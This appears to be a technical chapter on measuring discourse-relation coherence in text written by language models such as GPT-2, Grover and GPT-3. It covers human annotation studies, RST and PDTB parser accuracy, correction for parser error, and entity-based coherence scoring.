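A low alpha can reflect ambiguity in the text as well as annotators' mistakes. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind 300 labels from DiscoGeM, an English corpus of debates, encyclopedia articles and novels. Three crowdworkers had given these labels to 100 pairs of sentences. Only 35 per cent of the labels matched that of at least one other worker. Another 31 per cent differed because the text was ambiguous, and 11 per cent were errors that the researchers could not justify. They attributed most of the rest to complicated sentences and subtle cues that some workers missed.

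In one pair of sentences, the narrator fails his final exams, and by the summer of 1993 he has left the Côte d'Azur for a second-rate business school in Paris. Two workers labelled this a sequence in time and the third a cause. Both relations hold, since he went to Paris after failing and, presumably, because of it. In another pair, a man lowers a window while heavy rain is falling and shows his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker labelled the relation a concession, since people don't usually open windows in the rain, while another saw two things happening at once. They had focused on different parts of the second sentence.

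In the same study, some workers answered "no relation" when a sentence was merely hard to interpret, so a few such answers are not good evidence that the generated text is incoherent.

How an evaluator presents the options also affects agreement. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, had crowdworkers relabel about 6,500 items from DiscoGeM. The original workers had typed any connective they liked and then, if necessary, chosen a less ambiguous one. The new workers chose from a fixed list of 28. Both rounds collected about ten judgements per item. The most popular label took 51 per cent of an item's votes on average with free choice, but 40 per cent with the fixed list. Workers also used more of the rare relations when choosing from the list.

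The most popular labels from the two rounds matched for only 42.5 per cent of items. The figure rose to 70.8 per cent when the researchers accepted a match between any labels with over 20 per cent of the votes, so much of the apparent conflict came from forcing each item to have one answer. People had agreed more under free choice partly because they fell back on "and", which fits many relations. In one item, a speaker says some members of the European Parliament were worried about interfering in a member state, then calls the concern misplaced and explains why. Free choice gave conjunction, while the fixed list gave reason, in English and three other languages.

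Higher agreement doesn't always mean better data. For generated text, it seems fairer to accept a connective when a reasonable number of people choose its relation, even if more people choose a different one. But this rule also accepts more mistakes, particularly with few annotators, when two careless people can make a wrong answer look well supported.

### GPT-2 with its connectives hidden

Ko and Li studied the medium-sized version of GPT-2, which has 345 million parameters, in two conditions. In the fine-tuned condition, they trained it further on 122,499 exchanges from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between people playing invented characters. The model then generated replies to new prompts, including the connectives. In what they call the organic condition, they gave GPT-2 no extra training. They supplied the beginning of a human utterance, up to and including the connective,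 and the model generated the rest.

The two conditions therefore test different abilities. The fine-tuned model had to choose a connective and finish the sentence to fit it, while the organic one only had to write a clause that fit a connective chosen by a person. Ko and Li also used different sampling methods, keeping the one that gave better text in each condition. Because of these differences, the gap between the results can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

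The researchers searched GPT-2's output for 11 common connectives with a clause on either side and took about 1,200 sentences from each condition. They removed the connective from each sentence, and five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, filled each gap by choosing one of four groups of connectives or "none". In the fine-tuned condition, the workers also saw the prompt that GPT-2 was answering.

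At least three of the five workers agreed on 89.7 per cent of the fine-tuned sentences and 83.5 per cent of the organic ones. Alpha was 0.508 for the fine-tuned sentences and 0.382 for the organic ones. Ko and Li examined 70 sentences with no majority and found that often several relations could hold, and that in other cases the text was poor.

GPT-2's connective matched the majority relation in 81.5 per cent of the fine-tuned sentences and 74.9 per cent of the organic ones. The match was much closer where the workers agreed with each other:

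| Workers who agreed | Fine-tuned: share of sentences | Fine-tuned: GPT-2 matched | Organic: share of sentences | Organic: GPT-2 matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 40.9% | 94.0% | 27.7% | 92.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 27.5% | 75.6% | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 21.3% | 64.3% | 30.8% | 53.2% |
| 3 or more | 89.7% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 74.9% |

Ko and Li conclude that GPT-2 captured obvious relations better than subtle ones. That is plausible, but the table would look similar if GPT-2 had been equally good at both. When two of the five workers reject the majority answer, the majority may be wrong or the sentence may allow both answers, so a good connective will sometimes fail to match the majority answer. A sentence that GPT-2 wrote badly is also hard to interpret, which lowers both the match and the agreement among workers, so low agreement may reflect bad writing rather than a subtle relation.

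Most of the gap between the two conditions arises because organic GPT-2 wrote more sentences whose relation people couldn't agree on. If the organic sentences had the same proportions of five-, four- and three-way agreement as the fine-tuned ones, their match rates would average about 79 per cent, only two or three points below the fine-tuned figure. The disagreement may well reflect a fault in the text, but a different one from using the wrong connective.

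### How "and" and "but" hide the causal errors

An overall match rate is a poor measure of how often the rarer relations match, as Ko and Li's confusion matrix for the fine-tuned model shows. The matrix compares the relation people chose with the one signalled by GPT-2's connective, for the 1,023 sentences with a majority answer. The columns give GPT-2's relation, and the last row is calculated from the counts.

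| Relation people chose | Causal | Temporal | Contrast | Conjunction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 30 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 70 |
| Temporal | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Contrast | 10 | 4 | 312 | 32 | 358 |
| Conjunction | 23 | 1 | 68 | 441 | 533 |
| No relation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 65 | 60 | 399 | 499 | 1,023 |
| GPT-2 matched | 46% | 83% | 78% | 88% | 81% |

The matches on the diagonal add up to 30 + 50 + 312 + 441 = 833, or 81.4 per cent. Some would occur by chance, because both GPT-2 and the workers used conjunction often. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels, corrects for chance matches. Multiplying the two totals for each relation, adding the products and dividing by 1,023 squared gives an expected agreement of 0.398. Kappa is then (0.814 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398), or about 0.69, which most researchers would call substantial agreement.

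People judged only 30 of GPT-2's 65 causal connectives to be causal. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 35 to 58 per cent, but even 58 is far below the overall match rate of 81 per cent. The causal connectives have little effect on the overall rate because conjunction and contrast, mostly "and" and "but", make up 898 of the 1,023 sentences. If all 65 causal connectives had been wrong, the overall rate would have fallen only to 78.5 per cent. A program that wrote "and" every time would score 52 per cent against the same answers. Kappa doesn't solve the problem, since it also pools the relations. The simplest remedy is to report each relation separately, or to average the four match rates with equal weight, which gives 74 per cent here.

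*GDTB* (2024) shows that a lenient measure can have a similar effect. The paper used a model to add connectives to human-written text and had people check the results. When any connective with a suitable meaning counted as correct, always inserting the most frequent connective for a relation already scored 88 per cent.

Organic GPT-2 was worse than the fine-tuned model overall but apparently better at causal relations. In Ko and Li's matrix for the organic text, people judged 75 of the 121 causal connectives (62 per cent) to be causal. This may be because a person had chosen the "because" and had already written a first clause that called for one. For the fine-tuned model, the harder part may have been choosing when to state a cause. The difference is only just statistically significant, so the result needs repeating.

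The remaining 35 causal connectives were not all incoherent. People preferred "and" for 23 of them and a contrast for ten, and saw no relation in only two. One of Ko and Li's examples of a bad connective is "My husband is a detective so he loves my family". The two facts could be joined by "and", but neither follows from the other. In other sentences either "and" or "so" might work, and a majority for "and" would then show only a preference. The 54 per cent of causal connectives that failed to match is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many were misleading. Since the groups ignore direction, some of the 30 matches may also have had cause and effect reversed.

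### Repairing the connectives

Ko and Li also tried to correct GPT-2's connectives after it had written them. GPT-2 writes from left to right, so it produces a connective before it has written the second clause. The repair program could read both clauses before choosing. They built it from BERT, a language model that reads in both directions, and trained it on a million Reddit sentences with the connective removed. To teach it when no connective fits, they added 300,000 false pairs made by joining halves of sentences from different posts.

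For sentences with a majority relation, replacing GPT-2's connectives raised the match from 81.5 to 82.9 per cent in the fine-tuned condition and from 74.9 to 80.4 per cent in the organic one. Only the organic gain was statistically significant. Among sentences on which at least four workers agreed, the match rose from 86.8 to 89.2 per cent in the fine-tuned condition and from 86.6 to 91.4 per cent in the organic one, and both gains were statistically significant.

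The program changed "so" to "and" in the sentence about the detective. It changed "and" to "because" in a sentence whose speaker found it hard to get into college "and I'm still in a wheelchair", which makes one of two loosely related facts the reason for the other. It didn't change "I'm a housewife, but I also take care of my children", although Ko and Li consider that "but" implausible.

These gains leave out the worst sentences. The program predicted that no connective would fit in 4.4 per cent of the fine-tuned sentences and 17.5 per cent of the organic ones. Ko and Li treated these as incoherent, had GPT-2 write replacements, and excluded them from the comparison. A better connective can't make two unrelated clauses coherent. Repairing text by changing connectives is also risky, because a program can improve the score by making the text claim less, for example by replacing a false "so"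 with "and".

### Whole documents by people, Grover and GPT-3

Ko and Li's method can't show whether a program uses too few relations or fails to connect distant parts of a text. Hemmatian and colleagues addressed both questions with a corpus on one subject, the legalisation of marijuana, so that differences in topic would not obscure differences in structure. Of its 409 documents, Grover wrote 162, GPT-3 wrote 60, and the rest are news articles and Reddit discussions by people. Each generated document was prompted with a human one. The researchers spent some time adjusting the prompts and settings to get the most coherent output they could, so the results should, if anything, overstate how coherent the models' writing usually is.

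Assistants who weren't told each document's source rated how good it was as a narrative or an argument. Separately, annotators labeled nearly 27,000 clauses and the relations between them, using a set of relations based on Wolf and Gibson's. The researchers added labels for incoherent content, such as repetition or a relation that made no intuitive sense, so annotators didn't have to force a meaningless link into an ordinary category.

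| | Human | Grover | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause-effect relations per document | 3.56 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Narrative quality, out of 5 | 4.5 | 2.28 | 4.01 |
| Argument quality, out of 5 | 4.41 | 1.92 | 3.54 |

Grover used less than half as many cause-effect relations as people did. The gap was much smaller for temporal sequence, with 1.48 per Grover document and 1.9 per human document. Annotators also rated more than a third of Grover's relations as incoherent in some categories, including cause-effect, contrast and violated expectation, which is roughly what other schemes call concession. An average Grover document therefore contains fewer than about 1.2 coherent cause-effect relations. About three quarters of the shortfall against human documents comes from Grover writing fewer such relations, which a validity rate alone would not measure.

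GPT-3 produced fewer incoherent relations than Grover overall, but in some categories, such as violated expectation, up to half of its relations were still incoherent. With only 60 documents, the exact share for a rare relation is probably not very reliable. Relations in the generated documents also spanned less text than relations in human-written ones. Counts per document depend on document length, so a repeat of the study would benefit from also reporting relations per hundred clauses.

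Among the early models, Ko and Li's fine-tuned GPT-2 did worst with causes, and in the other study Grover and GPT-3 had particular trouble with causes, contrasts and violated expectations. The studies used different genres, labels and tasks, which makes their agreement on causes more convincing. The results differ somewhat on contrast, which GPT-2 got right 78 per cent of the time. Contrast may be easier in small talk, as in "I like dogs but I prefer cats", than in a newspaper argument that uses "although".

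### Relations and document quality

Documents with fewer, shorter and less coherent relations also received lower quality ratings. Hemmatian and colleagues present this link as a correlation, and there are good reasons not to infer that the relations caused the low ratings.

Human and generated documents differed in more than their discourse relations. Grover's text could contain factual errors, repetition or digressions, any of which would lower a rating even if the relations were sound. Some of these faults would also make the relations worse. The annotation counted repetition as incoherent content, so it partly overlaps with the ratings.

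The annotators may also have known which texts were machine-generated. *Can computers tell a story?*, an account of the same project by Wey, Hemmatian and colleagues, reports that Grover's nonsensical relations allowed annotators to guess perfectly which documents were written by humans. An annotator who recognises machine-generated text may rate its quality lower and be quicker to call its relations incoherent. This would strengthen the correlation even if neither judgement would affect the other when annotators didn't know the source.

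GPT-3 used slightly fewer cause-effect relations than Grover, yet its arguments scored 3.54 against Grover's 1.92, so the number of causal relations can't explain the difference. Their validity might, since GPT-3 made fewer incoherent ones, but GPT-3 was also a much larger model and had improved in other ways.

To test for causation, a researcher would have to change the relations and leave everything else alone, as Murray did with pairs of sentences. One could break a known number of causal links in good human-written articles and ask new readers to rate them. The reverse test would be to correct the bad links in generated articles and see how much their quality improves.

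Hemmatian and colleagues also offer several explanations for the weak relations themselves. Relations typical of arguments may be more abstract and so harder to learn, or the problem may be how developers trained these models. They also suggest that people leave many obvious causes unstated, so training a model to continue text would do little to teach it those causes.

### Judgements of newer models

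Very few researchers have asked people to judge individual relations in text from 2025 or 2026 models. The closest recent checks are small or have a different purpose, and most use models well behind the current best.

In *Discursive Circuits*, GPT-4o-mini continued a text after a given connective, much as GPT-2 did in the organic condition. One of the researchers checked 40 of the results and found them all valid. That is clearly better than 74.9 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the checker could see the connective and the researchers had already discarded some poor examples. With a sample of only 40, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

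Researchers who generate examples to train relation classifiers usually have a program check them. Yung, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters to write a second sentence with a specified relation to the first. When the prompt supplied a connective, a classifier accepted only 12 to 18 per cent of the results under the strictest check. Some of the rest may also have been valid, because the same classifier agreed with human labels on real text less than half the time. The researchers also read some of the examples themselves and found that the valid ones were textbook cases, less ambiguous than real writing. Prompting for a named relation may therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be in an ordinary essay.

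Mahmood, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Low-Resource Discourse Classification*, generated pairs in English and Urdu with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two other models. They kept pairs that had the right format and the requested label, but this filter doesn't test whether the relation holds. People reviewed the real Urdu text in the test set. Classifiers trained on the generated Urdu pairs did much worse on that test set than classifiers trained on the same number of human-checked pairs. The gap was 24 to 28 percentage points for four of the five classifiers they tried. Invalid relations could be part of the reason, but so could differences in style between the generated pairs and real articles.

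The best recent evidence from readers concerns whole stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate 200 short stories without knowing who had written them. People had written 50, and Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen-3-8B had written 50 each, all by rewriting an ending to fit a changed event. The human stories had the highest average score on every criterion, including whether the story held together without causal or contextual gaps. But these are small models, and the researchers picked the prompts on which the models' answers differed most.

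One example shows why a rating of a whole story is hard to interpret. Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks for something else he can afford. One annotator called this impossible, since he could afford nothing. Another supposed that he had forgotten only the money for the bicycle and still had his usual cash, and gave the story full marks for logic. Asking annotators about that link would have revealed their disagreement, which an average score conceals.

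The error rates for GPT-2, Grover and GPT-3 describe models from 2019 and 2020 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Repeating the studies would also take more work now. If only one relation in a hundred were invalid, finding 30 invalid ones would require checking about 3,000 relations, or 15,000 judgements with five people judging each relation.

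## Finding discourse relations with a parser

Collecting 15,000 judgements is expensive, and a study that compares several programs needs several times as many. A discourse parser, a program that finds the units of a text and labels the relations between them, can process thousands of documents at little cost. But it makes many mistakes, and they follow patterns. A parser that overuses one label, or is more accurate on one style of writing, can hide a real difference between two collections of text or create a false one.

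### The steps of an RST parser

An RST parser first divides the text into EDUs. Full stops mark many of the boundaries. The hard ones fall inside sentences, often with no punctuation, like the one before "because" in "The match is off because it rained all night".

The parser then builds the tree, often from the bottom up. *Can we obtain significant success in RST discourse parsing* (Maekawa, Hirao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which keeps finished pieces on a stack and unread units in a queue. At each step the parser either shifts, moving the next unit onto the stack, or reduces, joining the top two pieces on the stack into one. In the bakery text, the innermost pair is the bank's refusal and the sentence about the only bank in the valley, so the parser must shift all five units before it can join those two. It then joins the loan application to that pair, the broken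 oven to the result, and the closure to the rest. A text of n units always takes n shifts and n − 1 reductions.

Most parsers take the highest-scoring step each time and never undo it. If this one joined the closure to the broken oven as soon as both were on the stack, which would be reasonable because the oven is part of the reason for the closure, it could no longer group the oven with the loan. The relation at the top of the tree would probably change too.

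A top-down parser starts with the whole text, picks the best place to split it, and repeats this on each part until only single units remain. Maekawa and colleagues tested both top-down and bottom-up parsing with Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and got somewhat better results with bottom-up parsing.

Finally, the parser labels each join with a nucleus (left, right or both) and a relation. Maekawa and colleagues have the language model make these choices one at a time. If it produces a relation that isn't on the list, their program substitutes "elaboration", the most common label. This keeps the tree valid, but some "elaboration" labels in the output are there only because the model failed to produce a listed relation.

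### Precision, recall and the Parseval scores

Precision is the share of the items a parser reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall, so a parser can't get a high F1 by reporting everything or by reporting only the safest cases. For segmentation, the items scored are the points where units begin. For trees, they are the joins, and the scores are called Parseval scores. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) uses four of them. Span counts a join as correct if it covers the right stretch of text. Nuclearity also requires the right nucleus, Relation requires the right span and relation, and Full requires all three.

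Take a text with three units: (1) "The match is off" (2) "because it rained all night." (3) "The next one is on Saturday." An annotator joins units 1 and 2 as a cause, with unit 1 as the nucleus, then attaches unit 3 to that pair as an elaboration. The tree has two joins, one covering units 1–2 and one covering units 1–3. Three imaginary parsers make different mistakes:

- Parser A builds the right tree but labels both joins as elaborations.
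- Parser B joins units 2 and 3 first, as an elaboration, then attaches them to unit 1 as a cause.
- Parser C misses the boundary before "because", so it has only two units and one join, which it correctly labels as an elaboration.

| F1, per cent | Span | Nuclearity | Relation | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parser A | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Parser B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Parser C | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

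Parser B gets half the spans right only because the top join always covers the whole text. Parser C finds only one of the two joins, but that join is correct, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Precision and recall can differ only when the parser divides the text into units itself. If the evaluator supplies the correct units, the parser's tree and the correct tree both have n − 1 joins for n units, so the two measures are equal.

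Parser C has a higher Full score than Parser A, although neither found the cause relation. Parseval scores pool all the relations, so they don't measure how well a parser finds a particular one.

### Encoders, generative models and prompting

In October 2026 Gessler and Zeldes compared three ways of building an RST parser. The first takes an encoder, a language model that reads text in both directions, and adds small components that choose the boundaries, joins and labels. The second fine-tunes a generative model to reproduce the text with the parsing steps inserted. Both learn from hand-annotated trees. The third prompts a general-purpose model with a list of labels and five annotated examples. The model marks the units in one request and builds the tree in a second.

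The researchers tested the English parsers on 38 newspaper articles from the RST Discourse Treebank (RST-DT), using a standard set of 18 merged relations, and on 32 documents from a recent version of GUM, which covers 16 genres and distinguishes 32 relations. The parsers had to divide the texts into discourse units themselves.

| Model | Method | News: segmentation F1 | News: Full F1 | GUM: Full F1 |
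| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | Fine-tuned generative | 98.2 | 55.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Fine-tuned generative | 98.2 | 54.9 | 46.4 |
| Ettin 400M | Fine-tuned encoder | 96.7 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Prompted | 66.3 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Prompted, format enforced | 89.4 | 24.0 | 15.3 |

The encoder has 400 million parameters and Gemma 4 has 31 billion, yet the encoder is only 2.6 points behind on news and slightly ahead on GUM. When Gessler and Zeldes compared an encoder and a generative model of the same size and with the same pretraining, the encoder scored much higher, with 52.0 against 39.6 on news at a billion parameters each. The large generative models were better at segmentation, finding 97 to 98 per cent of the unpunctuated boundaries inside sentences on news, while the larger encoders found about 93 per cent.

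DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to produce a valid tree for nine of the 38 articles, and each failure counted as zero. The prompted Qwen model could write only valid trees but scored even lower, so formatting isn't the main problem. Sediqin and Argamon (2026) suggest in *RAG-RST* that such models lack the annotators' conventions, such as where elaboration ends and background begins. When they had Llama 3 label pairs of units, adding the 50 most similar labelled pairs to the prompt raised its F1 for relations from 0.738 to 0.788. These scores are for single pairs and can't be compared with scores for whole trees. Gessler and Zeldes left out the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic so that others could reproduce their results, and the strongest closed models might do better.

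Segmentation causes few of the remaining errors. With the correct units supplied, the Full score of the fine-tuned Gemma model rose only from 55.1 to 57.2. The parsers have more trouble finding the larger pieces of the tree. On news, all the fine-tuned parsers found over 90 per cent of the two-unit spans, but for spans of 9 to 16 units the best encoder found 59 per cent and the large generative models 50 to 54 per cent. On GUM, even the encoders got the span, nucleus and relation all correct for fewer than one in five spans of 17 to 32 units. This is a serious limitation for judging generated text, because Hemmatian and colleagues found that relations in generated documents span less text, a property that parsers measure badly.

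A parser's Full score of 55 is close to the agreement between human annotators, which is about 57. Some of the parser's "errors" in the other 45 per cent of the tree are therefore probably defensible readings, though the score doesn't measure how many.

The figures also depend heavily on the training data. For Basque, German, Persian and Chinese, whose annotated corpora are much smaller, the best Full scores ranged from 18 to 35. Gessler and Zeldes trained each parser only once, and repeated runs of the German encoder differed by up to 3.5 points, so small gaps between parsers may be due to chance.

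### The steps of a PDTB parser

A PDTB parser follows much the same procedure as the annotators. It first identifies which words are acting as connectives, then finds the two stretches of text that each one relates, called its arguments, and classifies the relation. Finally, it examines neighbouring sentences with no connective between them and either infers a relation from their content or determines that there is none.

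Errors accumulate from one parsing step to the next. Suppose a parser finds 94 per cent of the connectives, gets both arguments right for 80 per cent of those, and classifies 90 per cent of the remainder correctly. It then recovers only 0.94 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent, of the explicit relations. Published scores are often for a single step given correct input from the step before, so they are higher than they would be on raw text.

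The DISRPT competition tests steps separately in this way. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) reports results from five teams, each allowed one model per task with at most four billion parameters. The best mean F1 for finding connectives was 81.5 across 15 datasets. On the English PDTB it was 93.8, so this step is fairly reliable for English news. The best system for classifying relations, DeDisCo, had a mean accuracy of 71.2 per cent across 38 datasets. Its accuracy was 83.5 per cent on the English PDTB and 73.1 per cent on RST-DT.

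DeDisCo received the correct pair of units each time, along with the direction of the relation, for example from the cause to the result. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* reports that accuracy fell by more than 4 per cent on 32 of the 38 datasets when the direction was withheld, and by more than 10 per cent on 12 of them. A newly generated text does not come with that information.

### Implicit relations

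The 83.5 per cent also combines explicit relations, where the connective often identifies the relation, with implicit ones. Tests on implicit relations alone give much lower figures. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, sorted implicit relations from the PDTB into its four top-level classes. Their classifier, which also learned from explanations written by a large language model, had an accuracy of 73.1 per cent and an average F1 of 68.0 over the four classes. With finer labels, the best result that Yung and colleagues cite for the current version of the PDTB is 64 per cent, with an average F1 of 55, and they say progress has levelled off.

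One reason is that the test allows only one answer for most pairs, although two experts can be expected to disagree on about 44 per cent of implicit relations. Yung and colleagues trained one classifier on the majority label for each pair and another on the full spread of crowdworkers' answers. With 17 labels, the second was slightly better even at predicting the majority label, scoring 47 per cent against 44. It also better estimated how people's answers would divide, which helps an evaluator who accepts more than one relation as valid.

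Prompted models have generally done worse than trained classifiers here too. *BeDiscovER* tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on explicit and implicit relations together. The model averaged 47.4 per cent on PDTB-style corpora, where DeDisCo averaged 79.0. A more recent result from another framework suggests that the gap is narrowing. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* tested GPT-5.5 on dialogues between Minecraft players, translated into Japanese. The model's F1 rose from 0.41 with no examples to 0.72 with four complete annotated dialogues in the prompt. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters scored 0.79.

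Implicit relations are hard for a parser to identify, which can distort a comparison between writers. If a program writes "because" where a person would leave the causal link implicit, the parser will find more causal relations in the program's text, even if both texts contain the same number. The program would then seem to reason more only because it uses more connectives.

### Incoherent text still gets a tree

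An RST parser cannot indicate that a text is incoherent. Gessler and Zeldes's generative parsers, for instance, can stop only after joining every unit into a single tree. Given Hobbs's sentences about John's train journey and his taste for spinach, such a parser can choose only the nucleus and the label. It would probably choose "elaboration", which the parsers in that study predicted too often. The number of relations doesn't indicate coherence either, since any text of n units gets n − 1 joins.

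Preparing the training data can remove the few examples of disconnected text it contains. In the German corpus, annotators had left the headline of every article unattached, so Gessler and Zeldes followed DISRPT in deleting the headlines. One Persian document had two parts that its annotators had never joined, and the researchers joined them with the loose label "joint". These changes are sensible for comparing parsers, but they leave a parser with no examples of a text whose parts are unconnected.

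The PDTB has a "NoRel" label for unrelated sentences, but many classifiers can't assign it. DISRPT's common set of 17 relations has no equivalent, and Wang and Wu used only the four main classes. The label is so rare in the PDTB that a classifier that never predicted it would lose almost no accuracy.

Yung and colleagues included a "no relation" label, and one of their models predicted each crowdworker's answers. Two workers often chose this label when unsure, and the model predicted it too rarely for them because their use of it followed no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

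An evaluator who wants to detect unrelated sentences therefore needs a classifier that can label a pair as unrelated, and should test it on pairs known to be so. Ko and Li used mismatched halves of Reddit sentences, which are probably easier to spot than unconnected sentences in a language model's text, because those are usually on the same subject. A harder test would use pairs of sentences from different parts of one document, which people had confirmed were unrelated.

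### Parsers trained on human text

Developers train and test parsers on text that people wrote or spoke. Little is known about how often these parsers make mistakes on generated text, and the results for unfamiliar human text are mixed. DeDisCo's accuracy was 76.5 per cent on GUM but 68.3 per cent on GENTLE, a companion corpus of unusual genres, including poetry and legal writing, that it hadn't trained on. But when Maekawa and colleagues trained a parser on GUM and tested it on newspaper articles, it did nearly as well as earlier parsers trained on the newspaper corpus itself.

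Generated text could be easier or harder to parse than either. Current models often write tidy prose with plenty of connectives, which would help a parser. Invalid relations would make parsing harder, because they have no correct label.

In the Minecraft study, removing different parts of the fine-tuned parser's input showed that its predictions depended much more on the labels of the preceding relations than on the content of the preceding clauses. If parsers for written text behave similarly, they could also assign a plausible sequence of relations to clauses that don't connect. The players' dialogues about building with blocks are very repetitive, though, so the effect may be weaker in essays or news.

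Researchers could use Hemmatian and colleagues' hand-labelled corpus to test directly whether parsers make different mistakes on human and generated text, but they would first have to match its labels to the parsers'. The results would apply only to early models.

### How parser errors shrink a difference

Suppose that 10 per cent of the relations in a human collection are causal, against 5 per cent in a generated one. A parser has a recall of 0.6 for causal relations, so it labels 60 per cent of them correctly. It also has a false-positive rate of 0.05, meaning that it labels 5 per cent of all the other relations as causal. These figures are invented, but they are plausible for a relation that often has no connective. The share that the parser measures is

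measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The parser's figure for causal relations in the human text is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 10.5 per cent. For the generated text it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 7.75 per cent. People used causal relations twice as often as the program, but the ratio between the parser's figures is only about 1.35.

The parser labels 10.5 per cent of the relations in the human text as causal. This is close to the true figure of 10 per cent, but only because the number of causal relations it misses nearly equals the number it wrongly labels causal. Of the relations it labels causal, 57 per cent are causal in the human text and only 39 per cent in the generated text. An evaluator who read examples of these relations from the generated text would find that most are not causal, and might blame the program that generated the text for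 the parser's mistakes.

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This gives the correct shares, (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.10 for the human text and (0.0775 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.05 for the generated text. But the correction works only if the error rates are right for each collection. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.08 on the generated text, perhaps because the program often places loosely related statements side by side. The measured share is then 0.03 + 0.076 = 10.6 per cent, slightly above the human figure, and correcting it with the false-positive rate for human text would not recover the twofold difference.

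### Choosing and checking a parser

An RST parser suits questions about how a whole text is organised, although its larger spans are unreliable. A PDTB parser suits questions about connectives and neighbouring sentences. It is also better for finding neighbouring sentences that are unrelated, provided it has a label for such pairs.

Among RST parsers, a fine-tuned encoder is a sensible default for English. Gessler and Zeldes have released trained parsers for all five languages they tested, and the English encoders need far less computing power than large generative models. An encoder trained on GUM will probably suit stories, conversation or mixed material better than one trained on newspaper articles. A prompted model is easier to set up, but the evaluator should give it labelled examples, restrict it to valid output, and count the documents it fails on. Dropping those documents could bias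 the comparison, since they may well be the longest or least coherent.

The same version of the same parser has to process both collections. Even then, its error rates may differ between them, so people need to check a sample from each. The checkers shouldn't know what label the parser gave or who wrote the text.

An efficient way to do this is to sample separately from the relations the parser labelled causal and from the others. In the generated collection above, the checkers would find that about 39 per cent of the first group and 2.2 per cent of the second are causal. Weighting these by the size of each group gives 0.0775 × 0.39 + 0.9225 × 0.022, or about 5 per cent, which is the true share. If they check 300 relations from the first group and 1,000 from the second, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points.

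A simple random sample of 1,300 relations, without a parser, would give a margin of about 1.2 points, so at these error rates the parser adds little to the hand checking. It is more useful when it is more accurate, or when the relation is too rare for a random sample to contain many examples. For an easily recognised relation such as an explicit contrast, a much smaller check may be enough. Checkers should also note where the parser has selected the wrong units, since a sample of its output can't reveal relations between units it never connected.

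A published comparison should name the parser and its version, the corpus it was trained on, and the set of labels. It should give the parser's precision and recall for each relation that the conclusions depend on, measured separately on the human and generated samples, and report both the raw and corrected shares with their margins of error. If the evaluator can check only one of the two samples, it should be the generated one, because published scores give at least a rough idea of how the parser performs on human writing.

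## Turning discourse relations into a coherence score

A parser produces a list or tree of labels. To compare the coherence of two texts, an evaluator needs a rule that turns those labels into a number. Counting the joins in an RST tree would only measure the text's length. Most methods therefore train a program on texts of known quality, together with their relations, to find patterns that separate the good texts from the bad.

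### Following words through the relations

Some relations tend to come in a particular order. A contrast often comes just before a cause in news text, for example. In *Automatically Evaluating Text Coherence Using Discourse Relations*, Lin, Ng and Kan (2011) first tried to score a text by its sequence of PDTB classes, such as Comparison followed by Contingency. This worked very poorly because a short text has only a handful of relations. Swapping the two halves of a contrast also leaves the sequence unchanged, even when the swap makes the passage incoherent.

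The discourse role matrix records how each content word takes part in the discourse relations. It has a row for every sentence and a column for every content word, and each cell lists the word's roles in that sentence. A role consists of the relation's class and a number, 1 or 2, showing which of the relation's arguments contains the word.

Their example is a newspaper passage about copper. Japan normally depends on several mines, including Cananea and Highland Valley, but has recently bought its copper elsewhere. The third sentence expects the two mines to resume supplying Japan as they begin operating. In the fourth, an economist says that Highland Valley has started and Cananea soon will. Four columns of the matrix look like this:

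| Sentence | copper | Cananea | operate | depend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | Comparison 1 | – | Comparison 1 |
| 2 | Comparison 1, Comparison 2 | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | Comparison 2, Temporal 1, Expansion 1 | Comparison 2, Temporal 1, Expansion 1 | – |
| 4 | – | Expansion 2 | Expansion 1, Expansion 2 | – |

The program reads down each column and counts the transitions from one sentence to the next. If a cell contains several roles, it counts every combination. These four columns give 25 transitions, including those to and from empty cells. "Comparison 2, then Expansion 2" occurs twice, once for "Cananea" and once for "operate", so its share is 2/25, or 0.08. The program represents the text by the shares of all transitions over two or three sentences. A ranking program then learns which shares distinguish real articles from the same articles with their sentences shuffled.

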